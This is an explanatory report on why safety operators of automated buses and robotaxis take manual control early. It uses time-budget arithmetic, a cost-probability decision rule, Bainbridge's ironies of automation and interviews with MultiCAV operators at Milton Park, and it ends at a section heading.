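# Early manual takeover by safety operators of automated vehicles

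## What safety operators do and what counts as an early takeover

A safety operator is a trained person who supervises an automated vehicle, usually from the driver's seat, and can take manual control of it. Safety operators are also called safety drivers, test drivers or on-board operators. For most of a trip, the automated driving system (the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates) drives while the operator watches the road and the vehicle. A takeover is the change from automated to manual control.

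Operators often take over before anything has gone wrong. An operator who has ridden the same bus route for weeks knows where the vehicle brakes too hard or cuts a corner, and takes control before it gets there. It is hard to tell afterwards whether that was a good decision, because nobody sees what the vehicle would have done. Developers and regulators still count takeovers to judge how well these systems drive. The operators' habits are also relevant to how well people can supervise a machine that is right nearly all the time.

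### A trip on an automated bus

In December 2025 a small electric bus began running in automated mode between two park-and-ride sites in the south of Cambridge, England, via a large hospital and research campus. The trip takes a little over 20 minutes. Roger French, who writes about British buses, rode it early the next year and described the journey in BusAndTrainUser's *Autonomous bus trials in Cambridge* (2026). His driver, Sam, was one of four with special training for the route. On the first run the automation did not start, so she drove by hand to the far terminus and restarted the whole system. As she pulled out, a buzzer sounded and a light came on above the bulkhead to show passengers that the bus was driving itself.

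From then on Sam's hands were off the wheel, but she had to be ready to drive at any moment. The bus waited for a green filter light before turning right, and at roundabouts it gave way only to traffic that was going to cross its path. Putting a hand on the steering wheel, or a foot on the brake or accelerator, switches off the automation at once. Many test vehicles also have a button for this. But on a similar bus at Milton Park, a business park in Oxfordshire, operators most commonly used the brake, according to *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024).

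Sam warned her eight passengers to expect some harsh braking. French had already noticed that the vehicle braked this way for roadworks signs that stuck out from the kerb, which the software treated as hazards, and for the hump before a zebra crossing. Sam drove through the most complicated part of the campus by hand because the developers had not yet automated it.

Safety operators have duties besides driving and watching the road, some of which compete with watching the road. *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert*, in The Straits Times, describes the working day of Sherman Seng, an operator on a shuttle service in Punggol, Singapore. He starts at about 8am with vehicle checks, cleaning and a team briefing, and finishes at about 6.30pm. During rides he notes abrupt braking, sharp turns, hazard lights that fail to come on at stops and "indecisive" giving way, and engineers use his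 notes to improve the system. In Germany, *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator* (Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl, 2024) listed more duties, including dealing with passengers, passers-by, control centres and cleaning staff.

### Why the level of automation does not settle the operator's task

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the industry's standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere, in all conditions). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

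At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person is still driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education chart of the levels, draws its dividing line between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3 the person is not driving while the system is on and may look away, but must drive when the system alerts them. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the full standard, explains the difference by comparison with a fire alarm, which people can notice ringing without having monitored it. At Level 4 the system also deals with its own failures, such as by pulling onto the hard shoulder, and never needs a person to take over.

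A Level 4 vehicle under test fits this scheme awkwardly because its designers intend it to operate without a person, yet a test driver must supervise it constantly. SAE International classifies a prototype by the level intended for the finished product, so a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a test driver on board, and it is a mistake to call it Level 2. The California DMV took a similar position in a January 2026 draft, *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), under which having an employee monitor the vehicle does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

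That classification is reasonable for vehicles but a poor guide to what the people in them are doing. French gives the Cambridge bus as Level 3, with an upgrade to Level 4 planned if funding is secured, but Sam had to stay as attentive as a Level 2 driver and could not have read a newspaper until an alert sounded. She differs from a private motorist with a driver-assistance package in her training, her fixed route, and a system that its makers want to run alone one day. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) has a separate term for people in her position, "in-vehicle fallback test driver", and excludes tests of Level 1 and 2 features.

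Response times for Level 3 drivers and safety operators are not simply interchangeable. A Level 3 driver who looks up from a phone when an alarm sounds has to work out what is happening from scratch, whereas an operator has been following the scene all along, or should have been.

### Planned, requested, reactive and pre-emptive takeovers

A planned takeover occurs at a place, or in a condition, where instructions require manual driving. For example, Sam takes the wheel on her stretch of campus road on every trip, however well the bus has been driving.

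A requested takeover follows an alert from the system. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that depends on visible lane lines. It can handle a short gap in the markings by other means, such as following the vehicle in front, but if the lines stay obscured for longer, it alerts the driver, who resumes control. The standard uses the term "request to intervene" only for Level 3, since a finished Level 4 system should never depend on such a request. Prototypes follow this distinction less strictly, and Schrank and colleagues describe shuttle operators who intervene both at the automation's request and on their own initiative.

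The roadworks signs in Cambridge can illustrate the other two kinds of takeover. If the bus starts to brake hard for a sign and the driver presses the accelerator to carry on past it, the takeover is reactive, because the operator is responding to an error they have seen the vehicle make. If, on the next trip, the same driver presses the accelerator 20 metres before the sign, while the bus is still moving normally, the takeover is pre-emptive, because the operator expects an error or unwanted manoeuvre. Flower and colleagues found that operators at Milton Park did much the same at a spot where they had learned to expect harsh braking.

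In this report, an "early takeover" is a pre-emptive one. It can be hard to distinguish from a reactive takeover because errors do not always have a clear beginning. A bus that edges towards the kerb may be about to hit it or may be following its usual line, so an operator who grabs the wheel halfway through could reasonably describe the takeover as either pre-emptive or reactive.

### What a log can and cannot record

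A disengagement is the logged moment when the automated driving system stops controlling the vehicle. The log entry might include the time, the location, the speed and the control the operator touched, but it will not include the operator's reason unless somebody adds it.

The data sometimes allow a good guess at whether a takeover was reactive or pre-emptive. If a detailed recording shows that the bus was already braking hard for the roadworks sign, the takeover was probably reactive. Takeovers are much harder to classify when the possible error is one of omission. For example, a van may be standing in the lane and the bus has not yet slowed for it. One operator hits the pedal because they judge that the bus should already be braking. Another hits it at the same place as a precaution, having seen the bus brake late for vans on earlier trips. The first takeover is reactive and the second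 is pre-emptive, but speed, position and pedal input are identical.

California's official definition of a disengagement was also unclear about early takeovers. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, which applied to test vehicles in the state until its 2026 revision, defined a disengagement with a test driver on board as a deactivation after a technical failure was detected, or one where safe operation required the driver to take "immediate manual control". Read literally, this excludes a takeover that only spares passengers some discomfort. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Since the regulator described its own rule more broadly than the text reads, companies may well have differed in what they reported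 too.

Permit holders in California covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Their annual reports list occasions when a safety driver took control because of technical failure "or other concerns" (California DMV, *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test*, 2026). The California DMV wanted to stop the overreporting of routine events, so the new rules replace these reports with narrower ones, which cover only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This makes early takeovers harder to study, since a takeover in anticipation of an error would seldom qualify.

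### Silent failures and the time available

One reason for operators to act early is that systems do not always announce their errors. A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect or announce. The braking in Cambridge was a silent failure because the software had wrongly registered a hazard and so had no error to report. SAE International expects a Level 3 user to respond to alerts and to failures that are obvious without one, such as a tyre blowout that pulls the car to one side. That user would miss a silent failure that had no such obvious effect. To catch it, someone has to be comparing what the vehicle does with what it should do.

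Two measures describe how long that person has to act. Time to collision is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a bus travels at 10 metres per second (about 22 miles per hour) and a van is stopped 40 metres ahead, the time to collision is 40 ÷ 10 = 4 seconds. If the van is moving in the same direction at 5 metres per second, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the time to collision doubles to 8 seconds. The calculation assumes that neither vehicle changes speed.

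The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment at which action can prevent harm. It is usually shorter than the time to collision, because a bus cannot stop instantly. With firm braking of 4 metres per second squared, the bus in the example needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Braking must therefore begin within the first 27.5 metres, which gives the operator 2.75 seconds to notice that the bus is not slowing, decide that it is not going to, and get a foot to the pedal.

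The operator has those 2.75 seconds if the first reason to worry appears at 40 metres. An operator who already knows that the system brakes late for parked vans can treat the van as the first sign of trouble. If the van comes into view at 80 metres, that operator has 6.75 seconds with the same bus and brakes.

### What an early takeover is for

Safety operators take over to prevent crashes but also for other reasons, and in some services crash prevention may not be the usual one. Flower and colleagues report that by the second phase of the Milton Park trial, operators who took over pre-emptively did so more for comfort and to keep to the timetable than for safety.

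Sparing passengers a jolt can prevent injuries, because hard braking can hurt people even without a collision. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026), citing an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, reports that test drivers for the American robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there. The data are incomplete and concern people wearing seatbelts in cars. The Cambridge bus has no seatbelts, though it does not allow standing.

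Operators also take over to keep traffic moving, since an automated vehicle that hesitates at a junction may be safe but still hold up everyone behind it. Operators at Milton Park sometimes took control to get through junctions where human drivers routinely take risks, according to Milton Park's *The future of AV buses*. This aim can conflict with safety, because the operator replaces a cautious manoeuvre with a bolder one. It can also conflict with the purpose of a trial, because an operator who always takes over before the vehicle hesitates has no hesitation to document. In *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026), ComfortDelGro, the Singapore transport group behind Seng's shuttle, gives an over-cautious approach to a junction as an example of something operators should document so that engineers can adjust the software.

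A takeover can therefore be useful even if it doesn't prevent a crash. For example, if the bus would have braked sharply but harmlessly, taking over still prevented an unwanted manoeuvre. The term "unnecessary takeover" is best kept for cases where neither harm nor an unwanted manoeuvre would have occurred without the takeover.

### Where operators still ride in late 2026

Robotaxis have gone furthest in removing on-board operators. Waymo runs 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities, and on 2 December 2026 Uber and Motional, a developer backed by Hyundai, said they were removing the human supervisors from their cars in Las Vegas (The Straits Times, *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*). In November Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software developer Nuro began testing without a driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they plan a public launch in early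 2027 (Engadget, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, 2026). The Chinese carmaker Xpeng has started passenger rides with nobody in the driver's seat, eight months after it began with a safety operator there, and Baidu's Apollo Go offers driverless rides in Dubai (Global Times, *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*, 2026). Abu Dhabi has more than 120 vehicles without safety drivers (Rasheed, *Inside Abu Dhabi’s driverless future*).

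Tesla's reliance on human operators is less certain. In August, a crowdsourced tracker recorded 170 rides in Austin, Texas, over two weeks, none with a human monitor. But Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) also notes that some earlier rides that looked unsupervised had remote human drivers.

Buses and shuttles on public roads have been slower than taxis to drop the on-board operator. Singapore's automated vehicles still need one, and French wrote in March 2026 that British law also required one. Schrank and colleagues, whose interviews date from 2021, noted that German projects had treated the on-board operator as a stopgap. In 2024 they predicted that the role would last into the medium term because the technology was advancing more slowly than expected, a prediction that has been more accurate for buses than for taxis.

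Even automated taxis still need safety operators, because new companies start with them. California's 2026 rules require manufacturers to test with a safety driver before they test without one, and to do both before they apply for commercial deployment, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. A vehicle with an empty driver's seat can still have a human supervisor. AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport* reports that shuttles at the Estonian airport have carried maintenance staff between hangars without an on-board operator since the authorities gave permission in August, but each vehicle still has its own remote supervisor.

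## When taking over early is worth it: time, cost and probability

An operator who takes over early gains time, but the takeover may turn out to have been unnecessary. Simple arithmetic shows when the extra time is worth that risk, and why an operator who takes over too readily may never realize it.

### From the first sign to a slowing vehicle

Suppose an automated bus is not slowing for a van stopped in its lane. The operator needs time to recognise this as a sign of trouble, decide to take over and get a foot to the brake. The bus then needs time to respond, because its brakes take a moment to build up force and a heavy bus needs many metres to stop.

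In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineers Koopman and Osyk (2019) made this sequence part of a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. They set three conditions for testing with a human supervisor: the supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, the supervisor must then handle the failure adequately, and the vehicle's failures must be of a kind and frequency that people can supervise. The last condition concerns the vehicle because a more attentive operator will not make a test safe if the bus can swerve into oncoming traffic faster than anyone can turn the wheel.

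A vehicle travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about 40 metres to stop (17.9² ÷ 8). If the operator needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another 27 metres before braking starts, so it stops after about 67 metres. If a prepared operator needs only 0.5 seconds, it travels 9 metres before braking starts and stops after about 49. Both response times are illustrative, and experiments have measured a wide range. If the brakes need a further 0.3 seconds to take effect, both totals increase by about 5 metres.

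If the van is 60 metres away at the first sign of trouble, the prepared operator stops 11 metres short of it, while the other operator hits it at about 17 mph.

The time budget in this example is the 1.1 seconds the vehicle takes to cover the first 20 metres, because braking must begin within that distance. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for automated vehicles, defines a similar quantity for the vehicle's own emergency responses. Its "last safe intervention time" is how long a vehicle can stay on its planned path before it must start an emergency response to avoid unreasonable risk. If no response would remove the risk, the time is zero. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* instead measures the time budget from the start of an event to the impending crash. By that definition the operator has 3.4 seconds, although braking that begins after the first 1.1 seconds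 will not prevent the crash.

A pre-emptive takeover shortens the recognition and decision steps, because the operator has little left to recognise and may have decided to take over days earlier. The operator then only has to move a foot to the brake and wait for the brakes to act.

### The decision rule

If time to react were all that mattered, it would be best for operators to take over as early as possible, or never to switch the automation on. The argument for waiting is that most takeovers have drawbacks and most of the errors operators fear do not happen.

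Let *p* be the chance that the vehicle is about to make an error. If the operator acts early, there is the cost of the takeover, plus whatever harm the error would still do. If the operator waits, there is no takeover to pay for, but an error does its full harm. Acting early is therefore the better choice when

*p* × (harm if one waits − harm if one acts early) > cost of taking over.

The cost of a takeover and the harm it prevents can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. If a takeover has a cost of 1 and acting early reduces the harm from an error by 5, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the bus brakes harshly for a certain roadworks sign on one pass in three, the expected saving is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, so the operator should take over before the sign. If it does so on one pass in a hundred, the expected saving is 0.05, and the operator should not take over early.

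The second answer no longer holds if the error would cause a collision rather than a jolt. If the error would injure somebody and the harm difference is 500, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and an error on one pass in a hundred is far too frequent to let the bus continue. This reasoning supports an instruction that, according to *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?*, an older article on the testing of self-driving cars, companies like Google gave their safety drivers. The drivers were to take control at any sign of doubt, and not to let the car carry on towards children crossing the road to see whether it would brake.

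The drawbacks of taking over are easy to underrate. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator study in which 48 people drove on a two-lane highway with roadworks and could switch the automation on and off with a button. In the typical cases it presents, the car slowed sharply when the driver took control, whether the automation drove conservatively or aggressively. When the researchers simulated five human-driven cars behind it, the disturbance spread back through them and grew. The participants drove for about three minutes at a time and lost part of a cash bonus if they arrived late, so the study is better evidence that taking over disrupts traffic than of how much it would do so with a trained operator on a bus. On a trial, another drawback is the lost chance to document a fault.

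Instead of taking over or only monitoring, an operator can often hold a foot over the brake without pressing it. This leaves the automation on and brings the response time closer to 0.5 seconds than 1.5. It takes only some effort, so it can be worth doing at error rates well below those that would justify a takeover.

### Missed errors and unnecessary takeovers

So far *p* has been a fixed number for each place, but operators also watch the vehicle's behavior on the current pass. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, describes how to combine *p* with what the operator observes.

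Taking over when the vehicle was about to make an error is a hit, and letting the error happen is a miss. Taking over when nothing was wrong is a false alarm, or unnecessary takeover, and leaving the vehicle alone when nothing was wrong is a correct rejection. From 60 metres, a bus about to brake late looks much like one about to brake normally, so the operator has to choose how much suspicion is enough to act on. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more unnecessary takeovers. Reducing both requires better evidence or more skill in judging it.

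How much evidence the operator needs before taking over depends on how often the bus has erred at that location. With the costs above, the operator should take over once the odds of an error are better than 1 to 4 (20%). Where the bus errs on one pass in three, the odds start at 1 to 2, so the operator should take over unless the bus's behaviour at least halves them. Where it errs on one pass in a hundred, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the operator should take over only on seeing something about 25 times as likely before an error as before a clean pass. Two competent operators can therefore react differently to the same steering movement if only one of them knows how often the bus errs there.

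*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses the same factors to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. A supervisor who hardly ever misses a failure can therefore still be the worse choice if failures are rare and false alarms are costly.

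Waiting gives the safety operator better evidence. A bus that is going to brake for the van will usually have started a second later, so if it hasn't, it is more likely not to brake at all. But waiting also uses up a second of the time budget, so a later takeover prevents less harm.

As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose an operator who waits a second spots 90% of the errors and takes over needlessly on 10% of clean passes. Because these takeovers are late, they prevent only half the harm, 2.5 instead of 5. The table gives the total cost of 300 passes, counting takeovers and avoidable harm.

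| How often the bus errs | Take over early every time | Wait a second, then judge | Leave the bus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass in 3 | 300 | 385 | 500 |
| 1 pass in 10 | 300 | 137 | 150 |
| 1 pass in 100 | 300 | 41 | 15 |

On these figures, waiting is the best option when the error rate is between about 7% and 25%. The threshold for an early takeover has risen from 20% to 25% because the operator can now wait and still intervene. It would fall again if the operator had less time. In the 40 mph example, an operator who spent a second judging the situation would have a tenth of a second left to brake.

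Real operators judge the automation continuously, rather than once after one second. Zhong and colleagues model this process as a running total. The driver keeps comparing the automation's gap and speed with those they would have chosen, adds up the differences (with some random noise and an allowance for running late) and takes over when the total reaches a threshold. Distrust from earlier trips can make the total start above zero. When the researchers fitted the model to their simulator data, this starting value made little difference to whether drivers intervened. The result is only weak evidence against the importance of experience, because the researchers allowed the starting value to vary only between 0 and 10, against thresholds of 10 to 100, and nobody in the study had spent weeks on the same route.

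### How overriding hides the outcome

The operator can only estimate *p*. In the mathematical model used by *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from human interventions, the chance that a person intervenes depends on their mental model of the robot, meaning what they believe it will do in a given situation. If that belief is wrong, the interventions will be wrong too, and overriding makes one kind of wrong belief very hard to correct.

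An operator may start with no idea how often the bus brakes harshly at a new roadworks sign and treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The best estimate after some experience is (errors + 1) ÷ (passes + 2). If the bus brakes harshly on the first pass, the estimate is 2/3. That is a high estimate to base on one event, but it is reasonable for someone with no other information. Because it is far above the 20% threshold, the operator takes over on the next trip.

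If the operator instead let the bus drive past the sign and it behaved well, the estimate would fall to 2/11 (18%), just under the threshold, after eight clean passes in a row, and to 2/23 (about 9%) after twenty. But an operator who always overrides never sees a clean pass, so the estimate is still 2/3 at the end of the month, even if the true rate is one in a hundred or an engineer fixed the software in the second week. Because each trip past the sign goes smoothly, the operator can easily take this as proof that the takeovers are working.

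Organisation theorists call this pattern the "hot stove effect", after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that people who repeat what went well and drop what went badly become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. People who overrate an option discover their mistake because they keep choosing it, but those who underrate it stay away and so don't find out.

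This can happen even if an operator overrides on only some trips. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains when a bad first impression leads people to sample an option less often without avoiding it altogether. In one example, the true average payoff is zero. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average is too low by 0.14 standard deviations in expectation, and it is below zero about 59% of the time. A bad first impression lasts because it is averaged with only one new observation, while a good one is averaged with ten. Learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and so allow for the size of their sample, are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option.

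Denrell's learners have only their own experience to learn from, but operators can usually learn from others too. A colleague on the next shift may let the bus pass the sign and mention that it was fine. *Hot Stove Effect*, a short summary of this research, notes that other people often break the bias by exposing us to things we would have avoided, for instance when a boss tells us to do them. A trial manager could ask operators to let the bus pass the sign on quiet trips, with a foot over the pedal. Engineers can also use counterfactual replay, a simulation that estimates what would have happened without the takeover.

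Letting the bus through has a downside because, as Denrell and March point out, safeguards against rejecting good options too soon also make people persist longer with bad ones. If the true rate at the sign is two in three, eight trial passes will give passengers about five hard jolts, although a sensible operator would stop the trial after two or three. If the error could kill someone, no number of clean passes would justify running the trial on a public road, and the only acceptable way to find out is on a test track or in simulation.

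### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Overriding keeps an operator's estimate too high at places with a bad reputation. Everywhere else, a reliable vehicle tends to cause the opposite problem.

Bainbridge's (1983) classic paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both tasks depend on skills that people acquire and keep by running the process themselves.

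Manual skill fades without use. Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After enough time only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. This loss of skill matters at takeover, when something has probably already gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

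Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on how well it worked. An early takeover gives the operator practice at driving but no feedback on the prediction that prompted the takeover.

People also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act at once has very little information to go on. A safety operator who has been following the road is better informed, but attention declines over a long period of monitoring in which hardly anything happens.

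Automation can even hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A bus that steers against a slow pull to one side might look normal until just before it leaves its lane, when most of the time budget has gone.

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman applies the argument to cars with a hypothetical example. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one, but hardly anyone will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row drives through the thousandth. Koopman expects people to learn how ready they need to be for each feature separately, so the same driver might watch closely at motorway exits, where the car has struggled, and ignore traffic lights.

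The driver's loss of interest in stop signs is understandable. After 999 clean stops and no errors, the formula above gives an error probability of 1/1001, or about 0.1%, and at that rate nobody would take over to avoid a jolt. But a car that runs a stop sign can kill someone. If the harm difference is 5,000, the threshold is 0.02%, which is below the estimated error probability, so the driver should intervene, or at least cover the brake, at every sign. The rule can therefore require readiness that people are bad at sustaining.

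Koopman and Osyk calculate the rate of dangerous errors that get past both the vehicle and its operator by multiplying the vehicle's error rate by the share of errors the operator fails to deal with. Improving the vehicle therefore does not automatically make testing safer, because the operator may get worse at dealing with errors. Suppose a prototype makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its operator fails to deal with one in 1,000, so that one error gets through every 100,000 miles. If the developers improve the software until it errs only once every 1,000 miles, but the operator, now out of practice, fails to deal with one in 50, an error gets through every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. These figures are invented, and how much real supervision deteriorates has to be measured.

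Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. She advised against making the automation fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are more sceptical about remedies in general. They extend Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design.

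Bainbridge also mentioned a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought the case raised the question of how much skill matters to the individual. Skilled operators know they can take over if they have to, but without that assurance the job is very boring and still carries a lot of responsibility. Safety operators may also sometimes take the wheel to stay in practice or relieve boredom, and no estimate of *p* will account for that.

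### Where the assumptions fail on a real road

The decision rule treats *p* as constant at a given place, but a software update can fix one error and introduce another overnight, making the old record a poor guide. The formula for the estimate also requires passes to be independent, which they are not. Twenty clean passes on dry mornings are closer to one repeated observation than to twenty separate ones, and they are weak evidence of how the vehicle will perform on a wet evening with the sun low over the road.

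The rule also requires a single scale of harm, and the people affected would not agree on one. Passengers feel the jolts, drivers behind are delayed, and a pedestrian might be injured. Operators also risk being blamed. Koopman notes that people often presume the human supervisor is responsible for any crash, even when the automation was steering. An unnecessary takeover is unlikely to lead to an inquiry, so a self-interested operator will take over at a lower *p* than the rule's threshold.

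In the examples, an early takeover always works, but on the road the operator may brake too hard, steer the wrong way or take control just as the vehicle was about to deal with the hazard properly. Braking at 4 metres per second squared could hurt a standing passenger and may be impossible on a slippery surface. These problems increase the harm that remains after an early takeover, which raises the threshold.

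Nobody can do this calculation in 1.1 seconds. The rule is more useful to a team that reviews the record of a particular junction and agrees in advance what its operators should do there. The team has no record of an error that nobody has yet seen, so the operator will have to react as it happens.

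## What operators and drivers say about why they take over early

In interviews about their takeovers, safety operators describe being scared on the first day, a place where the bus always brakes too hard, and impatient drivers queuing behind. The fullest account comes from MultiCAV, the project that ran the automated bus at Milton Park. Flower and colleagues interviewed its six operators twice, about three months apart, and their trainer once, so the interviews show how the operators' reasons changed.

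### Six bus drivers and two routes

For five weeks in February and March 2023, the bus drove a 12-minute circuit of the business park, on two-lane roads with a 20 mph limit and some heavy lorries. For seven weeks in June and July, it ran between the park and Didcot Parkway railway station, a 10-kilometre round trip of about 40 minutes. The longer route had large roundabouts, traffic lights and a stretch where the bus could reach 40 mph, and the bus carried many more passengers on it.

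The operators were bus drivers from a depot in Slough, with 4 to 16 years of experience. Their employer, First Bus, picked them from applicants with good records on collisions and complaints, and looked for a positive attitude to the trial.

Their training took less than two days. The six of them first shared two or three hours on an old airfield runway, where they felt the bus drive itself. They then spent a morning in the classroom learning about its sensors, its screens and how to respond to hazards. After that they shared four hours on the park circuit, with at least two laps each in the driving seat. Nobody had to pass a formal test. Before the second route opened, the trainer took them round it and told them where they had to drive by hand, including a bridge with traffic lights near Didcot.

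The trainer, who worked for Fusion Processing, the company that developed the driving system, told the operators "if in doubt, take back control" and gave the example of a dog running loose near the road. He also advised them to take over if the bus did something that was dangerous and that they would not do themselves. This second test is stricter. A new operator may have doubts when the bus takes a corner on an unusual line, but under the second test the operator should leave the bus alone if the line is safe. The trainer added that the team wanted as much automated driving as possible, provided it was safe. The operators therefore had to judge for themselves how much doubt justified taking over.

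*Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019), a review for the same project, quotes a British government code of practice that already required safety operators to be able to "anticipate the need to intervene". Calvert, Parkin and colleagues expected attention to be the main difficulty.

Operators usually worked two days a week, from 7am to 6.30pm with two half-hour breaks. They worked in pairs and were originally meant to swap the driving seat every two hours. They found the work intense at first and changed to one hour, but went back to two within four days. They were used to driving ordinary buses for four hours at a time. The second operator could talk to passengers, and Fusion Processing's engineers were often on board too.

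### From general fear to particular places

In the first weeks the operators took over often, by one account "for every small reason". One, alarmed by how quickly the bus picked up speed, took control at every T-junction and roundabout. Another took over when a lorry came the other way, because he did not know whether the bus would drift towards it. He later thought that by the third or fourth week he would have trusted the bus in the same situation.

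Several operators worried about the bus's position on the road. Its programmed path sometimes took it closer to the kerb than a professional driver would go, and sometimes so wide on a left turn that the operators feared for oncoming traffic.

The operators made many of these takeovers pre-emptively, when they could not yet predict at all where the bus would make mistakes. An operator who had no earlier passes to judge by and believed the bus had an even chance of going wrong would be right to take over almost everywhere. The trainer remembered the first few laps as "a little bit tense" and encouraged the operators to override less.

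By the summer the operators took over less often for safety, and some of their takeovers happened at particular places. The bus tended to brake harshly near the entrance to an old power station, so one operator often drove that part by hand. On the 40 mph stretch, the bus sometimes swerved away from roadside bushes.

The operators acted on this knowledge by taking over more when passengers were on board or at busy times. When the bus was empty or traffic was light, they were prepared to let it drive nearly the whole route. This roughly matches the decision rule, since a jolt in an empty bus bothers only the staff and gives the engineers something to study.

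Comfort and traffic flow, the operators' main reasons for taking over at busy times, are hard to separate from safety. One operator complained that people tailgated the bus when they thought it was too slow, not realising that it might brake without warning. He wanted a sign on the back telling them to keep their distance, although the words "Autonomous Vehicle" were already there in large letters. Harsh braking could cause a collision when a car is following closely, so taking over to spare passengers a hard stop may also protect the driver behind.

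Some takeovers required no estimate of what the bus would do, because the developers had not switched on the function for passing stationary vehicles and the bus always stopped behind them. Sometimes it stopped so close that the operator had to turn the steering wheel fully to get round. Operators who took over sooner had more room to pull out.

On the first route, three operators estimated that they took over two to four times per 12-minute run, or 10 to 20 times per hour, not counting roadworks and places where they always drove by hand. A fourth usually took over only for roadworks or when the bus slowed unnecessarily for an oncoming vehicle. On the second route, one operator said that the bus failed to cope "maybe once or twice" a circuit, or about 1.5 to 3 times per hour. This rate is much lower, but it may leave out takeovers for comfort, and all of the figures are from memory.

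### The wary operator, the kerb and the decision to wait

One operator's caution lasted beyond the first weeks. On his first day, the bus began to creep forward at a T-junction and he took control. He told the interviewer about it in the spring and again in the summer, when he said he was still nervous there. If the service kept to its timetable, each operator supervised well over a hundred laps of the park in the first phase alone, so this one incident seems to have affected him more than many ordinary passes did. He may also have kept taking over at that junction and so seen few ordinary passes. Flower and colleagues record that he remained cautious, which could mean that he took over or that he only watched more closely.

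Another operator suspected that the drivers' habit of taking over had kept them from learning what the bus could do. He said the bus had never hit the kerb in automated mode, but added, "maybe we didn't give it the chance". The drivers had always taken control when they thought it was about to hit. In the last week of the first phase he stopped taking over in these situations, and the bus did not touch the kerb.

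This was a small test of what the bus would do if he did not take over, and a sensible one at low speed. It shows that operators can notice on their own that taking over hides what the vehicle would have done. His earlier takeovers may still have been necessary, since the engineers had been working on the bus in the meantime.

Other operators developed rules for when to wait. One took control only when the bus started to cross the white line. When it came out of a junction on the wrong side of the road, he let it settle if the road was empty and took over if there was traffic. Near a kerb, another thought it best to watch in the mirror how close the bus was going to get before acting. Waiting leaves less time to respond, which is acceptable when a slow bus is drifting gradually and nothing is coming, but much less so on a 40 mph road with lorries on the other side.

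During the second phase, an operator waited too long to take over at a roundabout in the park, and the bus went up on the kerb. He had waited because the bus often went close and usually corrected itself, and he was probably right about how often it did. Flower and colleagues report no safety incidents or near misses on either route, so the project evidently did not classify this event as one.

### Why the change was not only route learning

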